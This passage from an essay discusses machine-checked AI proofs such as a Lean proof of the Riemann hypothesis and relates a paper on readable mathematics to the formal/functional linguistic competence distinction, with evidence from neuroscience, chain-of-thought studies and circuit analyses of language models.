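The two versions can differ. Matemáticas y sus fronteras reports that no machine checks whether the statement in Lean matches the one in the paper, and that Anthropic published a list of differences. The paper obtains its operator as a limit "in norm", so the approximations get close to it at the same rate on all vectors of length 1. The Lean version uses a "strong" limit, in which they get close on each vector, but perhaps at different rates. One estimate also has a factor of two in Lean that is missing from the paper. These differences are small, and the audit confirmed that the Lean theorem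 answers the Hilbert-space question. But the computer has certified only the Lean proof, so a person still has to confirm that the five-page version makes the same argument.

By contrast, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, as 17 million lines of Lean. He found the proof with Claude and released it on November 20, 2026. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, notes that he did not publish a conventional paper in English. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported the same day that all 175,187 modules compiled, and one independent checker accepted the full proof in about 28 minutes. The next day, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026)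 certified the result.

Even this process required some human reading. The community first had to establish that the Lean statement really was the Riemann hypothesis, using a version that experts had already examined. The great advantage of a machine-checked proof is that someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can read the statement and leave the millions of other lines to the computer.

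Someone who wants to know why the result is true has a much harder task. Williams writes that the proof is so long, broad and rough that no one can yet say whether it contains the new ideas mathematicians had hoped for.

An argument's line count is a poor guide to its difficulty. Udinmwen (2026), in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*, reports that Claude turned the 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. Mathematicians had already understood that proof for decades, and the translation didn't make it harder. The Riemann proof could also have a manageable explanation, but somebody still has to write it.

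Experts can sometimes do this quickly. On October 6, OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis but has most of the same consequences. By October 19, number theorists had worked out how the proof works, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Alexander Dunn called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". He and Maksym Radziwiłł, who also read the proof, had pioneered some of the techniques it used, so they were unusually well prepared to understand it. A proof built from unfamiliar ideas would probably take longer.

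De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof is a proof partly because people can understand and share it. A reader who follows the argument has a reason to believe the theorem that doesn't depend on anyone's word. They are right that a Lean certificate doesn't give most mathematicians this, but "empty triumph" goes too far. Hundreds of papers and books explore what follows if the Riemann hypothesis is true. A verified proof of the hypothesis would make those results unconditional, and their authors could use them without understanding the proof.

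Boguraev and colleagues wrote that we gain only a limited amount from a system that proves theorems if it can't communicate its methods. The Riemann proof supports this point about methods, but it undermines their expectation that language models would produce mathematics people can interpret, unlike much of the output of symbolic solvers. Claude, a language model that learned from an enormous amount of human writing, helped produce 17 million lines that nobody has fully explained. Learning the conventions of human mathematics evidently doesn't ensure that a model's output follows them. The result also depends on what people ask for and how much work they put into the exposition, as the five-page paper shows.

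The mathematician Tarik Aougab would go further. In *Navigating the AI Crisis*, Aougab (2026) wrote in September that AI can assert new truths while adding almost nothing to collective understanding, and he advised students to practice explaining mathematics to one another. He regards mathematics as a human practice, so in his view even a perfectly clear machine-written proof could not replace people talking about mathematics. He does not object to people using AI to understand mathematics and then explaining it to others, and a readable hybrid system would suit that use well.

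## How the paper relates to formal and functional competence

Boguraev and colleagues do not mention formal or functional competence or cite the article that introduced the terms, although Mahowald was one of its two lead authors. Connecting the two papers is therefore an interpretation, but a useful one, because the earlier article separates skill with language from skill at reasoning, and mathematics written for readers needs both.

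### Two kinds of competence

In *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*, Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2024) define formal linguistic competence as knowledge of a language's rules and statistical patterns. "Formal" here refers to the form of language, not to formal proof. English speakers use this competence when they accept "blick" as a possible word but reject "bnick", or when they say "are" in "the dogs in my bedroom are asleep" although the nearest noun, "bedroom", is singular. Functional linguistic competence is the ability to use language to do things in the world. It draws on formal reasoning, world knowledge, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people, none of which is specific to language.

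A model can have formal competence without functional competence. In research led by Weissweiler, later a coauthor of the mathematics paper, some models recognized the pattern in "the better the syntax, the better the semantics". But when told that the syntax was better, they had trouble inferring that the semantics was better too.

The distinction is a response to two fallacies. One is that anything good at language must be good at thinking, which led people to see intelligence even in Eliza, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. The other is that a model that is bad at thinking must be a bad model of language. These claims are logically equivalent, since each is the contrapositive of the other, but the first tempts enthusiasts, who infer intelligence from fluent text, and the second tempts critics, who see wrong sums and conclude that models have nothing to teach linguists.

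### Mathematics and language in the brain

The main evidence for the distinction comes from neuroscience. Brain scans show that certain areas, mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, respond reliably when people hear, read or produce sentences. This language network does not respond when people do arithmetic, reason logically or work out what a computer program does. Logic and mathematics engage the multiple demand network, a different set of regions that is active in many kinds of difficult task. It supports reasoning even when a problem is stated in words, as problems for a language model usually are.

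Scans show which brain areas are active during a task, but injuries can show which ones the task doesn't require. Some people with severe aphasia, usually after a stroke, have lost nearly all their ability to speak or understand language but can still solve arithmetic problems and play chess, so their calculations evidently don't depend on sentences.

This evidence is about calculation and reasoning, so it doesn't show how the brain handles the habits of mathematical writing. For example, someone with aphasia who can work out 7 − 5 might or might not find x(y + z) = xy + xz more natural than its reverse. Mahowald and colleagues report no such test.

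### Conventions, intentions and calculation

Reading a textbook line that turns 3x + 9 into 3(x + 3) takes several skills. Readers use their knowledge of the conventions of written mathematics when they expect 3x rather than x3. They infer the writer's intention when they expect the factor x + 3 to cancel soon, and they calculate when they multiply out the brackets to check that the two expressions are equal.

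The 2024 article puts calculating and proving under functional competence. Knowing the conventions looks more like formal competence, although the article is about languages such as English and doesn't discuss notation. The comparison is inexact, because a reversed equation breaks no rule of algebra and so is more like saying "pepper and salt" than making a grammatical mistake. Inferring an intention belongs to pragmatics, which Mahowald and colleagues say can fall under either competence, depending on the inference. They report that models came close to human performance on metaphors and polite deceits but had trouble with sarcasm and jokes.

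The experiments in the mathematics paper mainly test knowledge of conventions. The experiment on the order of equations and proofs uses a standard method for testing grammar. Futrell and Mahowald (2026) explain the method with an example in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*. GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵, which is 64 times lower, because its words are rarer. Researchers therefore compare sentences that differ in only one respect, such as "the keys to the cabinet are" and "the keys to the cabinet is". Boguraev and colleagues likewise changed only the order of the expressions, which tests knowledge of the pattern but not of the reason for it.

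Their argument, however, is mostly about intentions, as their hopes for tutors and readable proofs show. The "better the syntax" example is a warning against assuming that a model understands what follows from a form just because it has learned the form. A more direct test would state a goal and measure the probability a model assigns to each form. The model should favor 3(x + 3) if the next step is to divide by x + 3, and 3x + 9 if the next step is to add 2x − 4.

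### Distraction as a weakness and as a clue

The two papers seem to disagree about irrelevant text. Mahowald and colleagues counted a model's sensitivity to rephrased prompts as a weakness, along with the way an irrelevant claim between a premise and a conclusion can distract the model. Later the same year, Mahowald and his coauthors on the mathematics paper suggested that some sensitivity of this kind might be a feature.

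Both papers judge models against what people do, which removes much of the disagreement between them. The 2024 article objects that noise affects models in ways that it does not always affect people. It criticizes models less where people also have trouble, citing a finding that GPT-2's apparent errors in subject–verb agreement occurred on sentences that are also hard for humans. By this standard, adding the shoe size is a worse error than subtracting the small kiwis.

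But the same wrong answer can have different causes. A model that subtracts the kiwis may have inferred too hastily that the writer had a reason to mention their size. That would be social reasoning, a functional skill, badly applied. Or it may have learned that an extra number near the end of a school problem usually needs subtracting. The mathematics paper gives a reason to preserve only the first kind of sensitivity. One could try to distinguish the two by telling the model that a computer had inserted details at random. A model reasoning about the writer should then ignore the size of the kiwis, while one following a pattern would probably still subtract.

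### Dividing the work

Mahowald and colleagues speculate that models, like brains, may need separate mechanisms for formal and functional competence. Developers could join distinct components, such as a language model and a calculator (what they call architectural modularity), or specialized parts could develop inside a single network during training (what they call emergent modularity). They think that building in the separation is perhaps the safest route to humanlike use of language.

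In one such design, a language model translates a question into code and another program works out the answer. Tenenbaum (2026), a cognitive scientist at MIT and a coauthor of the 2024 article, still recommends this approach in *Language Is Not All You Need*. He wants language models to turn sentences into probabilistic programs, which represent uncertain beliefs about a situation, and other software to reason with those programs.

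The hybrid systems in the mathematics paper have a different purpose, which is to produce steps that a person can follow. Modularity is meant to make a system more capable, so readability has to be a separate goal. In the problem about bunnies on the grass, a system that translates and solves can send either x + 3 = 5 or x = 5 − 3 to its solver, because no person has to read the equation. In a hybrid system, the choice of equation matters because a person has to read it.

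In September 2024, the month the mathematics paper first appeared, Mahowald also coauthored *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024), a study of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The study gathered 1,218 comparisons of models with and without such steps from 110 papers. The steps raised average scores by 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, the average rose only from 56.1 to 56.8. The researchers' own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, up to 95 percent of the gain came from questions with an equals sign in the question or the model's response.

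To find out why, they separated planning from execution. In one problem, Courtney says there were 48 people, and Kelly says Courtney overstated the number by 20 percent. Planning means seeing that 48 is 1.2 times the true number, and execution means dividing to get 40. Models wrote their plan as a short program, then answered immediately, worked through the program step by step, or passed it to software to run. Having a plan explained little of the improvement. The written steps helped mainly with execution, which the software usually did better.

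These results support giving the calculation to a symbolic tool, but the tool cannot correct a bad plan. Someone who reads Courtney's problem hastily takes 20 percent off 48 and gets 38.4, and a computer will do that subtraction correctly even though the plan is wrong. Careful attention to wording matters most in the planning. The study covered models that were prompted to write out steps. Sprague and colleagues called for models with more training in this kind of reasoning, and developers have since built them.

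### Looking for separate mechanisms inside models

In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) tested whether emergent modularity already exists. They studied five open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on five formal and five functional tasks. One formal task was to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb. One functional task was to continue "The war lasted from the year 1842 to the year 18" with a number above 42.

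For each task they looked for a circuit, a small part of the network that can do the task nearly as well as the whole. To test a circuit, they ran the model on the normal text but replaced all activity outside the circuit with activity from an altered text, such as "The key on the cabinet". They then calculated the circuit's faithfulness:

F = (m_C − m_∅) / (m − m_∅)

Here m is the whole model's score on the normal text, m_∅ is its score on the altered text, and m_C is the circuit's score. Suppose the score is the probability of plural verbs minus that of singular verbs, and the whole model scores 0.9 on the normal text and −0.7 on the altered text. A circuit that scores 0.66 then has a faithfulness of 1.36/1.6, or 0.85. The researchers chose the smallest circuit they could find with a faithfulness of at least 0.85. For verb agreement, these circuits contained on average 0.71 percent of a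 model's connections.

They compared circuits by overlap and cross-task faithfulness. Overlap is the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. For example, two circuits of 100 connections each that share 20 have an overlap of 20/180, or 0.11. Cross-task faithfulness is how well the circuit for one task performs another.

| Pair of tasks | Median overlap | Median cross-task faithfulness |
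|---|---|---|
| Both formal | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Both functional | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on direction |

The overlap figures give little support to the idea of a language network like the brain's, since even the formal tasks shared few connections. The other measure gives more support, because circuits did somewhat better on tasks of their own kind, and the formal tasks formed their own cluster when the researchers grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them. The separation was clearer when they built circuits from whole components or single neurons instead of connections.

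Hanna and colleagues also examined sums such as 25 + 3 in one model, Llama 3 8B. The circuit for arithmetic had little in common with those for grammar, as the brain evidence would suggest. But it didn't overlap much with the circuit for the task about years either, although both tasks involve numbers. Low overlap is weak evidence of a boundary between language and reasoning, because the circuits for nearly all the tasks had little overlap with one another. None of the tasks tested the conventions of written mathematics. If someone found the circuit behind the preference for the natural order, they could run it on verb agreement and on sums to see which it resembles more, and whether that preference therefore belongs with formal competence.

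### Objections to the distinction

The article first circulated as a preprint in 2023 and soon drew criticism from two sides. Leivada, Dentella and Murphy (2023), in *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models*, deny that models have formal competence. ChatGPT did not consistently detect agreement errors, and once justified its verdict by saying that "was" is in the past tense and agrees with "sounds". They argue that a person might overlook such an error but would never give that explanation. They also object that language and thought may develop together even if an injury can later separate them. That is a fair point about development, but the patients show that an adult can calculate with very little language.

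The ChatGPT examples depend on asking a model to judge sentences explicitly. In *Large language models have learned to use language*, Lupyan (2025) replies that his five-year-old uses language very well but can't say what makes a sentence ungrammatical. He adds that models without further tuning seem unable to make explicit judgments, although their probabilities reflect grammar. Likewise, a model may prefer the natural order of an equation without being able to explain it, and a good explanation wouldn't prove that the model follows the convention when it writes.

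Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, think it is too early to deny that models have functional competence. A person with aphasia can demonstrate thought without words, for example by composing music, but tests of reasoning in language models rely on text. A correct answer might come from reasoning or from associations between words. They add that people often reason badly, yet nobody concludes that they can't think. They still consider the distinction between formal and functional competence useful.

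Mathematics partly avoids the problem of testing through text. Lean accepts or rejects a proof regardless of the prose around it, so fluent writing can't disguise a failure to prove the theorem. But there is no such independent check on a tutor's skill at inferring what a student meant.

Mahowald and the linguist Richard Futrell argue that language models can teach linguists a great deal but do not replace linguistic theory. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), their reply to commentators, they reject the assumption that a system that learns from strings of words can represent only surface patterns. They also warn against treating the current limits of research on models as permanent. But they concede that models trained only to predict text lack rich communicative goals, and they expect that interaction with people and other agents can help supply those goals.

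This concession is compatible with the Communicative Math Hypothesis, because a model can learn the traces of other people's intentions without having any of its own. That isn't enough for tutoring, though, because a tutor has to fit its explanations to a particular child.

Futrell and Mahowald also borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that a pattern can be real and useful for explanation even if no single mechanism corresponds to it. For example, most people believe that the moon is not made of cheese, but few have stored a specific thought about it. One could similarly defend the formal/functional distinction as a good description of what models do, even if their circuits don't divide neatly. This defense would not support the further speculation that separate mechanisms make models better, which would require evidence about the mechanisms themselves.

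### Which judgments time has overtaken

The 2024 article reported that GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers but not three-digit ones, and that GPT-4 did well with small numbers but not large ones. It predicted that progress would come from combining language models with systems built for reasoning. Its description of what models can do is out of date, since general-purpose models now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

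The larger argument holds up better. Mahowald and colleagues wrote that functional competence was not out of reach for language-based models. They claimed that word prediction alone seemed insufficient, and the strongest models now have a great deal of other training, including reinforcement learning. The success of these models doesn't show whether they contain specialized parts, and Hanna and colleagues examined far smaller models.

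Progress has also been uneven. According to Tenenbaum, in December 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got a perfect score on the AIME, a very hard contest for American high school students, but scored below 75 percent on a contest for third and fourth graders. Models released since then may have closed that gap.

The distinction separates two kinds of ability, and a system may have either, both or neither, so it doesn't depend on models being bad at mathematics. A pocket calculator can multiply but has no language, and GPT-2 wrote grammatical English that often made little sense. The Riemann proof adds a case that the 2024 article did not discuss, in which a language model reasons correctly without giving a readable explanation.
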